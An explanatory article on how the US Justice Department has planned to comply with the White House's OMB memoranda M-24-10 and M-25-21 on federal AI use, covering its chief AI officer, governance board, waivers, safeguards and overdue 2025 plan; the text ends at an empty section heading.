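# The US Justice Department's AI compliance plans under OMB memoranda M-24-10 and M-25-21

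## What the two White House memoranda require of agencies

The US Department of Justice, like every federal agency that uses artificial intelligence, has to publish a compliance plan explaining how it will follow the White House's rules on the government's own use of AI. The department's plans matter more than most because its components (its bureaus, divisions and offices, such as the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration) use AI to identify, investigate and classify people. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management instructions to agencies, sets the rules and has already changed them once.

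OMB gives these instructions in memoranda, which are letters from its director to the heads of agencies, numbered by fiscal year. Shalanda Young's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, or M-24-10, came out on 28 March 2024 and carried out President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI. Russell Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, or M-25-21, came out on 3 April 2025 under President Trump and rescinded M-24-10. A memorandum binds agencies but is not a statute, so a later director can rescind it. Both directors wrote that their memoranda create no rights for the public, so a person whom an agency wrongly flags with non-compliant software has no legal claim under either one.

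The plans themselves are required by statute. The *AI in Government Act of 2020* directed OMB to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI within 270 days and to update it every two years for a decade. OMB issued the first memorandum about two and a half years late. Within 180 days of the memorandum or any update, each agency head must send OMB a plan "to achieve consistency" with it and post the plan on the agency's website. An agency that neither uses AI nor expects to may instead post a statement saying so. Some people who commented on the draft of M-24-10 wanted the plans kept private because they feared publication would help attackers. OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that the act requires publication. The 180-day deadline fell on 24 September 2024 under the first memorandum and on 30 September 2025 under the second,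 and a further plan is due every two years until 2036.

### Officials, boards and inventories

Vought told agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" but kept most of the administrative structure Young had required. Each agency still needs a Chief AI Officer (CAIO), who coordinates its use of AI and is responsible for managing the risks. In large departments, including Justice, the CAIO must be a senior executive. These departments also need an AI governance board chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent, with the CAIO as vice-chair. Young required the full board to meet at least twice a year and gave a seat to officials responsible for equity. Vought dropped both rules but kept the seats for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. He also required agencies to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept the risk of a use of AI.

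Agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI use cases, each meaning one particular use of AI for one purpose. Congress also imposed this duty, through the Advancing American AI Act, printed in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 40—Public Buildings, Property, and Works*. The Act requires the inventories for five years from early 2023 and lets agencies withhold sensitive law enforcement information. For use cases that agencies didn't list individually, M-24-10 required public totals, including how many affected rights or safety and whether they met the safeguards. M-25-21 has no such requirement, an omission that mostly affects readers interested in policing.

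M-24-10 and M-25-21 use the same definition of AI, taken from a 2018 defense act. It covers machine learning and generative AI, and no system is too simple to qualify, but it excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

### Which uses need extra safeguards

Neither memorandum requires special treatment for most federal AI. Agencies have heavier duties for AI that affects people's rights or safety, and which systems count depends heavily on the memoranda's definitions.

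Young used two categories. Rights-impacting AI was AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision about a specific person or entity, with a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. The safety-impacting category took in AI that triggers an action, or supplies a principal basis for a decision, where the result could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Vought merged the two into "high-impact AI". The test is whether the AI's output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions", and whether those in turn have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of these:

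- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources

The environment is gone from the list. Otherwise the merged category covers about the same ground.

Neither memorandum defines "principal basis". Suppose an investigator runs a photograph through face-matching software, receives a list of candidates and checks each one by other means. Whether any of the safeguards apply depends on whether the software's output counts as a principal basis for the decision to pursue one of the candidates. Both memoranda list uses that OMB presumes to be covered. Under M-24-10, the presumption arose as soon as the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed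 activity, and the agency then had to argue that the use was not covered. Under M-25-21, it arises only for AI that already serves as a principal basis for the decision. Vought explained in a footnote that AI can form part of a decision process in a high-impact field without being high-impact. Having a human in the loop is not enough by itself to take a use out of the category, but an agency can cite it when arguing that the use is not high-impact.

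The definition of high-impact AI leaves room for interpretation in federal hiring. M-25-21's list of high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening, but in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI used to support the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

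These are the law enforcement uses on the two lists.

| Law enforcement use | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments about individuals | Yes | Yes |
| Identifying criminal suspects | Yes, and predicting perpetrators' identities | Yes |
| Predicting offenders or victims | Yes | Not named |
| Forecasting crime | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting gunshots | Yes | Not named |
| Detecting weapons or violence | Yes, as safety-impacting | Yes |
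| Tracking vehicles over time in public spaces | Yes, license plate readers included | Yes |
| Biometric identification (face, iris, fingerprint, gait) | Yes | Yes |
| Sketching faces | Yes | Not named |
| Reconstructing faces from genetic information | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring social media | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring prisons | Yes | Not named |
| Forensic work | Analysis of criminal evidence; forensic genetics | Digital forensic techniques |
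| Cyber intrusions | Yes, in investigations | Yes |
| Tracking individuals' physical location | Yes | Yes |
| Decisions on sentencing, parole, supervised release, probation, bail and pretrial release or detention | Yes | Yes |
| Recidivism | Predictions | Determinations |

Some uses missing from Vought's list may still fall under its other entries. A gunshot detector arguably detects violent activity, and a prediction that a named person will offend is a risk assessment about an individual. Neither list is exhaustive, so an unlisted use is still covered if it meets the definition. Prison monitoring and forensic genetics are clearer omissions, and the omission of prison monitoring matters especially for the Justice Department, which runs the federal prisons. Young had also presumed, outside the law enforcement heading, that AI for detecting emotion or deception affects rights, but Vought's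 list has no such entry.

### The minimum practices

OMB requires safeguards, which it calls minimum risk management practices, for AI in these categories. M-24-10 set nine for all covered AI and six more for rights-impacting AI. M-25-21 has a single list of seven.

| Safeguard | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Purpose, data and risks; agencies should not use AI whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks | Purpose, data, costs, effects on privacy and civil rights; signature of the official accepting the risk |
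| Testing before use | In a real-world context, with results that show benefits and adequate mitigation | Tests and mitigation plans that reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Independent review | A practice of its own | Part of the impact assessment |
| Monitoring | Continuous, plus human review and new tests at least yearly | Continuous, plus periodic testing and human review "where feasible" |
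| Operator training | Yes | Yes |
| Human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Human review and appeal | Rights-impacting AI only | All high-impact AI, "when appropriate" |
| Outside views | Consultation with affected communities (rights-impacting AI only) | A way for users and the public to send feedback, "where appropriate" |
| Plain-language public notice | Yes | No |
| Tests for disparities between demographic groups | Rights-impacting AI only | No |
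| Notice to people whom an AI-based decision harms | Rights-impacting AI only | No |
| Opting out in favor of a human | Rights-impacting AI only | No |

One change increases protection by extending appeals to AI that affects safety. The signature requirement is also new, and it is useful because it identifies who decided to go ahead. That person must receive the independent reviewer's comments before signing.

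In police work, losing notice matters more than losing the opt-out, which was never available where an agency used AI solely for a criminal investigation. Young accepted that notifying someone during an active investigation may be impractical, but suggested disclosing the use of AI later, for example before a defendant's trial. M-25-21 has no similar provision.

The most important change is probably the end of required disparity testing. Under M-24-10, an agency using face recognition had to check, in real conditions, whether accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups. It had to mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, and stop relying on the AI for decisions if it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. Under M-25-21, the agency's impact assessment must still describe any data about legally protected classes and any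 planned steps against unlawful discrimination, and the agency must still monitor for effects that may violate civil rights law. As worded, an agency could meet these requirements without comparing error rates between groups.

### The deadline and the duty to stop

M-24-10 gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to put its practices in place for existing uses of AI "or else stop using" the AI concerned. The draft had set the deadline at 1 August, which commenters called too soon. M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had implemented the practices. Tools that agencies should have stopped using after the first deadline therefore got a second deadline sixteen months later. Agencies must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not comply.

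Agencies must stop using noncompliant AI, but neither memorandum sets a penalty for those that don't. One commenter doubted that OMB had the power to order such a shutdown, and OMB cited the two AI statutes and its older authority over federal information technology. Other commenters wanted OMB to tie agencies' budgets to compliance, but OMB declined to commit to that in advance.

### Waivers and the other ways out

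Both memoranda, under nearly identical rules, allow waivers that excuse a particular use of AI from one or more of the minimum practices. The CAIO decides whether to grant a waiver, in coordination with other relevant officials, and cannot delegate the decision. After a risk assessment specific to the system and its context, the CAIO must find in writing that meeting the requirement would either increase risks to safety or rights overall, or "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Cost and lack of time are not grounds in themselves, though an agency might try to argue that they create such an impediment.

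Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, the CAIO must report its scope, justification and supporting evidence to OMB, but neither memorandum requires OMB to approve the waiver. The CAIO keeps a central record of waivers and reassesses a waiver if the use changes significantly. Waivers have no expiry date, but the CAIO must certify every year that each one remains valid. The agency publishes a summary of each waiver and its justification, "to the extent consistent with law and governmentwide policy", or states that it has none. OMB added the annual certification and the public summary after commenters objected that CAIOs would have too much discretion. Some had wanted time limits, or no waivers at all.

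Under M-24-10, an agency could ask OMB for an extension of up to one year for a use of AI that could not feasibly comply. It had to apply before 15 October 2024, explain how it was limiting the risks in the meantime and show how it would reach full compliance. OMB, not the CAIO, decided whether to grant the extension, and it did not allow renewals. M-25-21 has no extension clause, so an agency that was not ready on 3 April 2026 must either obtain a waiver or switch the system off, unless it can show that the safeguards never applied.

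The last route is a finding that a use on the presumed list does not meet the definition. This goes further than a waiver because it removes every minimum practice at once, and M-25-21 made it easier to obtain. Under M-24-10, only the CAIO could make the finding, based on a documented risk assessment, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, "an appropriate agency official" can make it and notify the CAIO in writing. The CAIO may overrule the finding and gives it to OMB on request. The table of deadlines at the end of M-25-21 is slightly inconsistent with the text, since it has agencies report these findings directly to OMB. Agencies must still publish a summary of each finding, so outsiders have some chance of seeing how the definition was applied.

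M-24-10 exempted only two activities from the minimum practices: evaluating products for purchase and controlled testing done to meet those practices. M-25-21 added an exemption for any pilot of "limited scale and duration" that the CAIO certifies and tracks centrally. People who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out where possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. M-25-21 sets no maximum length or size for a pilot, and its requirement to publish summaries does not mention pilots.

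Neither memorandum covers AI used as a component of a national security system, so no CAIO waiver is needed for it. Commenters warned in 2023 that an agency could use a trivial security purpose to shield law enforcement or immigration tools. OMB replied that Executive Order 14110 required the exclusion and that federal law limits which systems qualify. The intelligence community, which by statute includes the intelligence elements of the FBI and the DEA, is separately exempt from the minimum practices. Whether those practices apply to AI at the FBI or the DEA can therefore depend on which part of the organization is using it.

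## The October 2024 plan, the Emerging Technology Board and Jonathan Mayer

Attorney General Merrick Garland appointed Jonathan Mayer, a Princeton computer scientist with a law degree, as the Justice Department's first CAIO and first Chief Science and Technology Advisor on 22 February 2024, five weeks before Young issued M-24-10. According to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Designates Jonathan Mayer* (2024), the adviser would counsel the department's leaders on technical matters such as cybersecurity and help recruit technologists. As CAIO, Mayer would work on AI across the department and with other agencies, and would lead the Emerging Technology Board (ETB), which became the department's AI governance board.

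The department put Mayer in its Office of Legal Policy, which develops major policy initiatives, rather than in the office that runs its computer systems. The chief AI officer (CAIO) reported to the deputy attorney general, the department's second-ranking official, who was then Lisa Monaco.

For *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a Stanford University study, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) searched public sources for the CAIOs of 266 federal agencies and found 80. Seventy-one of them also held another executive or administrative post, often that of chief information officer. Judging only by each person's previous job, Justice was the only agency to hire from outside government, though Mayer had earlier worked for the Federal Communications Commission and for Kamala Harris in the Senate. Three of the 80 had doctorates in computer science, three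 had law degrees, and only Mayer had both.

He was also likely to leave fairly soon. Mayer started at the end of January 2024, committed to at least twelve months and planned to then return to his university, according to Princeton University's *DOJ designates Mayer to serve as first chief science and technology adviser* (2024). He has since returned, and Princeton's *Jonathan Mayer* profile lists his Justice Department job as past service. He does not appear to have published an account of that job, so the compliance plan is the best evidence of the system he was trying to build.

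### A late plan for an unfinished system

The plan was due on 24 September 2024. The next day the department said it would post its plan soon, according to FedScoop's *U.S. agencies publish plans to comply with White House AI memo* (2024), which had already found 22 other agencies' plans online. In October Michelle Ramsden, a senior lawyer in the department's Office of Privacy and Civil Liberties, told a cybersecurity summit that a draft of its AI guidelines was complete and would come out "as soon as possible". Biometric Update's *US Justice developing AI use guidelines for law enforcement, civil rights* (2024) described these as guidelines for law enforcement, but Ramsden was probably talking about the compliance plan. It was online by 20 October, when Wang and colleagues stopped collecting data. They found that five of the 24 largest agencies had published late: Justice, Education, Commerce,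 the Small Business Administration and the Social Security Administration.

A delay of a few weeks did little harm by itself, but much of the Department of Justice's ten-page *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) concerns things that did not exist yet. The department says it is "standing up" an impact assessment process, "launching" a testing program and "designing and implementing" a way to collect data on its own AI. Agencies had less than two months left to put the minimum practices in place.

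### Who sits on the board

Monaco announced the ETB in 2023, before Mayer's job existed, as a group that would advise the department's leaders on the ethical and lawful use of AI, according to the Department of Justice's *Readout of Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco's Trip to New York and Connecticut* (2023). In *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks at the University of Oxford* (2024), she still described it as a place where law enforcement and civil rights staff would advise her and Garland. By October 2024 its role had grown beyond giving advice, and it also had to review individual AI systems under M-24-10.

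Young had wanted the CAIO to be vice-chair, but at Justice the CAIO chairs the ETB unless the deputy attorney general attends, which the plan does not require. This may formally satisfy the memorandum, but it also means that someone who ranks well below the FBI's director could chair a meeting about an FBI system.

Twenty components have seats:

- the FBI, the DEA, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives, the Marshals Service and the Bureau of Prisons
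- the Antitrust, Civil, Civil Rights, Criminal, National Security, and Environment and Natural Resources divisions, and the executive office for US attorneys
- the Office of Justice Programs and the National Institute of Justice, which handle grants and research
- the Justice Management Division, which includes the chief information officer and the cybersecurity staff
- the Office of Legal Policy, the Office of Privacy and Civil Liberties, the Office for Access to Justice, the Office of the Pardon Attorney and the executive office for the organized crime drug task forces

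Staff from the offices of the attorney general, deputy attorney general and associate attorney general also regularly take part, as do the legislative and public affairs offices. The Executive Office for Immigration Review, which runs the immigration courts, has no seat on the board, although its judges decide whether people may stay in the country.

Each member represents a component on the board, keeps it informed, prepares papers, joins working groups and votes. The department did not explain what members vote on, what majority they need or how often they meet. The CAIO decides the most important questions here, which uses need safeguards and which get waivers, so members' votes on them are only advisory. The board's strength is that people who know the systems and people who know civil rights law look at the same list. But the heaviest users of AI also review one another, and an FBI representative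 who is hard on a DEA system can expect the DEA to be hard on an FBI system later.

Outsiders have no seat on the Emerging Technology Board. In 2024, Monaco ran a series of meetings called Justice AI with academics, companies and civil society groups, and had reached the sixth by the time of the Department of Justice's *Update on Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco's Justice AI Convenings* (2024). In the plan, the department promised to turn these meetings into recurring events that would gather views on its general approach and on types of AI such as face recognition. It did not explain how these general events would satisfy the requirement in M-24-10 to consult the communities that a particular system affects.

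### One use case through the procedure

In an invented example, a law enforcement component wants to buy software that searches street-camera video for people who match a witness's description. The software returns a ranked list of clips, which investigators use to choose whom to question.

The component first reports the software on a standard form and states whether it thinks the use affects rights or safety. If the component does not report it, the ETB may still find the purchase, because it also checks procurement, privacy and information technology records. This cross-check is one of the better ideas in the plan, because an inventory based only on self-reporting would tend to miss the systems that most need attention. Components must report every use except types that the ETB and the CAIO have expressly listed, and the CAIO must certify that each use left out of the public inventory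 meets published criteria.

The ETB then reviews the submission and consults the component, giving priority to uses that raise new questions about OMB's definitions. Mayer, as CAIO, makes the decision. The component would struggle to keep the video software out of the rights-impacting category, because identifying suspects is on Young's list of uses presumed to belong there. The department promised to treat every listed use as covered unless "unusual facts" made it significantly less risky than a typical use of its kind. Having an investigator watch every clip before acting would presumably not count as unusual, because people normally use such software that way. The department's test was stricter than the one in Young's memorandum, which let an agency overcome the presumption by showing that the output was not a principal basis for a decision. The department had no other criteria of its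 own for categorizing AI.

The next step is an AI impact assessment, which the Office of Privacy and Civil Liberties coordinates together with the ETB and the CAIO. The department modeled it on its existing privacy reviews, in which a component fills in a short initial assessment to determine whether a system needs a full privacy impact assessment. This approach is practical because the components already have staff who know how to complete the forms, and the department can hold up a system that has not been through the process. But a privacy review mainly describes what data a system uses and what could go wrong, and an office can describe the video software carefully without learning how often it picks out the wrong person.

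To find that out, the department planned a separate program of quantitative tests "in real-world settings". The plan does not describe specific tests, such as running the video software on footage of known people and comparing the number of wrong matches and misses for different groups. The department did not name the testers, the measures or the error rate that would be too high, and it did not commit to publishing results. This may be reasonable at the pilot stage, because a sensible error rate for sorting tips would be a poor one for choosing suspects, but it leaves the CAIO without an agreed standard for rejecting a system.

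The component has to put the minimum practices in place and document them, and the ETB and the privacy office check the work. The CAIO then has four choices:

1. Permit the use, if it meets the requirements.
2. Waive one or more requirements, on the grounds allowed by M-24-10.
3. Suspend deployment, if the component has not started using the software.
4. Order the component to stop, if it has.

To suspend or terminate the use of AI software, the CAIO would follow the department's existing procedures for stopping technology that breaks its privacy or information technology rules. A component that later changes the software or uses it for something new has to report it again.

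Waivers follow much the same process as categorization. The CAIO records the reasons for each decision and issues guidance when a case raises a significant new question. The department had "not developed distinct criteria" for waivers, so the only tests were those in the memorandum, including the one about critical operations. Almost any investigative tool could look critical to the people who use it, so without further criteria, the meaning of "critical" would depend on who was CAIO when the first hard case came up.

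### The promised dates

The department set itself these targets, each introduced in the plan with the words "aims to":

| Work | In 2024 | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Prioritized rights- or safety-impacting uses | All rights- or safety-impacting uses |
| Quantitative tests | Pilot tests of selected uses | All rights- or safety-impacting uses |

The department did not say how many uses it would prioritize or how it would choose them. It could have met the 2024 targets with one pilot test and a few assessments.

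Under these targets, many existing systems would miss Young's deadline of 1 December 2024. The department expected to rely on extensions and make "minimal use" of waivers, which was better for outside control because extensions needed OMB's approval. But the timing was tight. The plan came out about when extension requests were due, and a system tested in the last weeks of December 2025 would have met the department's own target but missed the end of its one-year extension.

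The department also wrote that the CAIO would terminate any deployed use that lacked the minimum practices and had no waiver. It did not mention extensions there, though it surely meant to spare systems that had one.

Monaco had set a higher standard at Oxford. She said that if the department wanted to use new AI to help identify a suspect or support a sentencing decision, it "must first rigorously stress test" the system. She was speaking of new systems, whereas the plan allowed a similar system already in use to run untested for most of 2025 if OMB agreed.

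The people and rules behind the 2025 targets were unlikely to last until the targets fell due. Mayer's minimum commitment ended in January 2025, and Vought rescinded M-24-10 that April. The Department of Justice's *Shaping the Department's Artificial Intelligence Efforts 2021-2025*, a summary of the work of Monaco's office, describes a "comprehensive AI governance program" that includes testing. The summary gives no figures for completed assessments or tests, so it does not show whether the department met its 2024 targets.

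### How much power the CAIO had

On paper, Mayer could stop a system at any component without the board's consent. But the department twice made his authority "subject to the overall Department governance structure" and cited two legal provisions. The first, section 509 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, gives the attorney general nearly all the powers of the department's officials. The second is a regulation that lets the deputy attorney general exercise those powers. Either of them could therefore overrule Mayer on any decision, including terminations.

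The department needed some rule like this because an OMB memorandum cannot take away powers that a statute gives the attorney general, but it attached no procedure to the rule. If the FBI appealed an order to switch off a tool and won, the plan would not require anyone to record the reasons, tell OMB or publish the outcome. The deputy attorney general would be a likely judge of such an appeal, and would have to weigh the CAIO's findings against the needs of agents in the middle of a case.

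Most of the department's AI systems are commercial products. The department admitted that it generally has no access to their code, models or data, and promised only that the ETB would "consider" how to get more access through its contracts. Testers can still score the video software's answers without seeing its code, but they would struggle to explain a bad result, for example by checking whether the vendor trained the software on too few faces of one group, or to know that an update had changed how it works. A department that buys its AI would therefore need contracts that require access, notice of updates and cooperation with tests, which would be harder to arrange for systems it had already bought.

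The department acknowledged that money and hiring rules limited how many AI specialists it could employ. Many agencies reported similar limits. Wang and colleagues found barriers described in 28 of the 42 plans they examined, with resources and expertise among the most common.

To compare the plans, the researchers reconstructed OMB's template from phrases that recurred in several of them, turned it into 58 yes-or-no questions and scored the answers as full, partial or absent. The study does not discuss Justice's score. Compared with the totals for all agencies, Justice's plan looks fairly thorough on inventories. Only 15 of the 42 agencies described a procedure for uses they might leave out of the public list, and Justice described one in some detail. It was behind on generative AI. Twenty-five agencies had already developed internal guidance, while Justice was still "nearing issuance" of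 its own.

These scores measure whether an agency addressed a topic, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they could not judge whether anything worked. Drawing on interviews with CAIOs, they also warned of "compliance theater", by which they mainly meant that short deadlines and paperwork would crowd out leadership on AI innovation, not that agencies were faking their safeguards. For a department that investigates people, though, faked safeguards seem at least as serious a danger, and a plan that leaves out error limits and testers gives little protection against them.

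Publication could have compensated for some of this by letting outsiders check the work. The department offered to publish its governance documents, its guidance on categorizing AI, the status of its waivers and its records of how particular uses met the minimum practices. It qualified each offer with "to the greatest extent possible". The department has good reasons to withhold some facts about investigative tools, such as details that would help a suspect avoid detection, but it did not say what it would withhold, who would decide, or whether it would at least publish totals for the withheld records. Under those terms, it could keep its promise without publishing anything about the video software's waiver or test results.

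## The plan due in September 2025 and the department's AI leadership since

The October 2024 plan is the latest that the Justice Department is known to have published. The next one was due on 30 September 2025, but a web search on 6 December 2026 did not find it. Because the 2024 plan implements a memorandum that Vought has since rescinded, outsiders can't tell which of the plan's procedures the department still follows.

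### Fourteen months of delay

On 16 September, only two weeks before the deadline, OMB (2025) issued guidance setting out the questions that agencies' new plans had to answer. Much of the federal government shut down on 1 October because Congress had not agreed on funding. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* reports that its reporters found about 20 plans. For nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies, they found neither a plan nor the AI strategy that large agencies had to publish by the same deadline. The Justice Department mentioned the shutdown in its reply to the reporters and indicated that it was working to post later.

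The shutdown explains only part of the delay, since it began the day after the plan was due and ended on 12 November. Other departments published their plans in the meantime. In June 2026, a table kept by Carahsoft, a company that sells software to governments, listed compliance plans for twelve of the fifteen cabinet departments, all except Justice, Defense and Education. It dated the Department of Health and Human Services' documents to 4 December 2025. The table may have gaps, but there is better evidence for Justice.

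That evidence is the Department of Justice's *Fiscal Year 2025 Chief Data Officer Annual Report* (2026), which went to Congress in April 2026. It lists four pieces of work that the chief data officer and the chief information officer's staff would "continue coordinating" with the CAIO to complete:

- an interim AI policy
- an AI strategy and compliance plan
- an AI governance rubric
- an AI literacy campaign

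The department gave no dates for any of them and did not say what the rubric would contain. It may have sent OMB a draft of the plan privately, but it evidently still didn't consider the plan finished half a year after the deadline. The interim policy was probably late too. Agencies had until 29 December 2025 to issue internal policies on acceptable uses of AI, according to the National Law Review.

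The deadline for having M-25-21's minimum practices in place was also 3 April 2026, so components such as the FBI had to apply the safeguards while the department was still writing its own AI policy. They may have had internal instructions or kept using the 2024 procedures, but outsiders cannot tell.

The department had taken some steps in response to the memorandum. In the same report, it said it had answered OMB's request for AI budget proposals, proposed two generative AI uses for a pilot and started updating its internal policies. The department also published its 2025 inventory, which has 315 entries according to MeriTalk's *DOJ says AI use cases grew nearly 31% in 2025*.

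OMB told agencies to post their plans on the AI pages of their websites. On 21 November 2026, the Department of Justice's AI page, *Super Intelligence*, linked to the inventory but not to any compliance plan.

### A strategy from 2020

The AI strategy has been overdue for even longer. The only public one dates from December 2020, when the Department of Justice (2020) set goals to train and hire staff, improve data, govern AI and adopt more of it. It gave most of the work to its Data Governance Board and its council of chief information officers. Some of the tasks were sensible, such as finding ways to audit AI models and deciding when components should be able to intervene in a system and modify it, and the department was still working on these four years later. But the strategy has no deadlines for these tasks and no separate category for AI that affects people's rights. Components were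 to set up testing "as appropriate" for their resources and missions, which allowed a busy component to do little testing.

In late 2024 the department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, criticized it for lacking an updated public AI strategy and warned against waiting for AI to cause problems before addressing its risks, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department OIG calls out lack of an updated public AI strategy*. A department spokesperson pointed to the new compliance plan and noted that M-24-10 did not require a strategy until March 2025.

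This reply was fair at the time, but later events have weakened it. The March 2025 deadline passed, Vought replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 a few days later, and the new September deadline passed as well. In April 2026 the Department of Justice was still referring Congress to the 2020 document as its AI strategy.

### What a plan has to answer

An agency meets the requirement by answering every question in OMB's short template. The first part covers barriers to using AI, sharing of code and data, and recruitment. In the second, the agency states which offices sit on its governance board, whether the board consults outside experts, how the agency is updating its policies (including those on generative AI), and how it ensures that its inventory is complete. The third part covers safeguards.

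The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, DC, published a plan with a full set of answers. The agency is small and reported no AI that needed a waiver, but its work is close to the Justice Department's. OMB's questions on safeguards and the agency's answers are roughly as follows.

| OMB's question | The supervision agency's answer |
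|---|---|
| How do you decide which uses are high-impact? | By OMB's definition, plus criteria such as physical harm, civil rights and the degree of automation |
| Do you have your own criteria for waivers? | No use needs a waiver; policy will develop over time |
| How do you issue, deny, revoke, certify and track waivers? | A process will follow once the agency approves its AI policy |
| How will you document and validate the minimum practices? | The CAIO grants waivers only when necessary and keeps records of decisions |
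| What controls keep noncompliant high-impact AI from being "deployed to the public"? | Guidance to staff about M-25-21 |
| How will you terminate noncompliant AI? | Incident response plans, redress for people harmed and regular reviews |

Some of these answers explain little about how the safeguards work. Asked how it would check that systems followed the minimum practices, the department described how it would excuse systems from them. Its answer on termination doesn't identify who would order a system switched off. The department's 2024 plan was clearer on both points. Under that plan, the ETB and the privacy office would check each component's work, and the CAIO could order a shutdown.

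A law enforcement agency could also answer the question about controls truthfully while leaving out its investigative tools. Agents who run a face-matching program in an office use it on members of the public, but they have not, in the ordinary sense, deployed it *to* them.

The Department of Homeland Security is a closer match for Justice in size and in the sensitivity of its work, and Carahsoft's table dates its plan to the day of the deadline. According to FedScoop, Homeland Security had built the risk management framework it promised a year earlier, and its CAIO decides on waivers together with a senior AI official from the component concerned. Homeland Security also tracks waived practices in its inventory, and the rest of the waiver process mostly follows M-25-21's rules. Involving the component's official is a useful addition because the CAIO can hold that person responsible for the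 facts. Homeland Security didn't disclose whether it had granted any waivers.

It was typical in this respect, as none of the agencies whose plans FedScoop read reported having approved a waiver, and four confirmed that they had found no use that needed one. The 2025 plans differed only slightly from those of 2024. Outsiders might therefore have learned less than they hoped from a Justice plan, particularly since OMB has agencies use the inventory instead to report whether each use meets the minimum practices.

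Justice could not have reissued its 2024 answers unchanged. It had expected to rely on extensions for systems that weren't ready, and M-25-21 doesn't allow them. It had planned to finish testing by the end of 2025, so a new plan would have been a natural place to report progress. In 2024 the department was also working on a final face recognition policy to replace an interim one from December 2023. The most important thing the missing plan would reveal is probably whether the department kept its strict "unusual facts" test for exempting uses on OMB's list, because the test determines which systems get any safeguards.

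### The search for a chief AI officer

Nearly two years after Mayer left, the public still doesn't know who, if anyone, is the department's CAIO. M-25-21 gave agencies 60 days to appoint one, according to Mondaq's *OMB directs agencies to accelerate AI adoption and devise governance strategy*, so the deadline was in early June 2025. In its April 2026 data report, the department wrote that its chief data officer had worked closely with the CAIO during 2025. Someone was probably doing the job then, perhaps in an acting capacity, but the report doesn't name that person.

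The Department of Justice then advertised the post, again combined with that of Chief Science and Technology Advisor, and took applications until 10 June 2026. The advertisement called for "deep technical knowledge" of how to evaluate AI models, including for bias, and experience leading technology projects in investigative, legal or similar settings. An advanced degree in a technical field was "highly desired" but not required. Few people meet these requirements. They suggest that the department wanted someone who could question a vendor's test results.

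Mayer worked in the Office of Legal Policy but reported to the deputy attorney general. The new CAIO would report to the head of that office, the Assistant Attorney General for Legal Policy, "or as otherwise delegated". Daniel Burrows has held that position since February 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Daniel E. Burrows*, he came from the White House staff secretary's office and had earlier been chief deputy attorney general of Kansas. His job also includes helping to select federal judges.

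A CAIO who wanted to stop an FBI system would thus have a policy official between them and the deputy attorney general, who can overrule either of them. A well-connected superior might help the CAIO in such a dispute, but would be unnecessary if the CAIO had direct access to the deputy.

On 19 October 2026, four months after applications closed, GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* listed the holder of the Justice post as "Unknown". A search on 6 December found no appointment since. The recruitment has not necessarily failed, since candidates for senior executive posts have to pass background checks and, in most cases, a review by the Office of Personnel Management, which can take months. GovCIO Media also could not identify the CAIO at Energy, Homeland Security or Housing and Urban Development. The White House's AI website used to list every agency's CAIO,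 but no longer does.

Uncertainty about who holds the CAIO post is a bigger problem at Justice than at most agencies. If the post is empty, no one at the department can properly grant a waiver or certify a pilot, so a high-impact system that missed the April 2026 deadline would generally have to stop. If someone is acting as CAIO, that person may be making these decisions about FBI and DEA systems without being publicly identified. By contrast, *Department of Labor Compliance Plan* (Kuppa, 2025) includes the names of the CAIO who prepared it, Kuppa, and the deputy secretary who issued it.

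Limited funding may also restrict what a new CAIO can do. Nikki Collier, the department's chief information officer, told a conference in November 2026 that adopting new technology depends on funding and added, "I haven't got any new money" (Wilkinson, 2026, *DOJ's top IT official wants to 'tear down' legacy systems*). Collier was talking about technology in general, but testing AI systems also costs money.

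### Does the Emerging Technology Board still meet?

It is unclear whether the ETB still meets. Neither the April 2026 data report nor the CAIO job advertisement mentions it, but this is weak evidence that the department has abolished it. The data report is mainly about another body, the Data Governance Board. The chief data officer chairs that board, which has set up a group for staff interested in AI. The advertisement makes the CAIO responsible for "coordinating enterprise AI governance", which could easily include running the ETB.

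The department does need a board of some kind, because M-25-21 required large agencies to convene one within 90 days, by early July 2025. Keeping the ETB would have been the easiest way to comply. But M-25-21 sets no minimum number of meetings, so the ETB could continue to exist but rarely meet. The template includes a question about the board's member offices and plans, and a published answer would at least show whether the ETB is still the board.

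### From AI to SI

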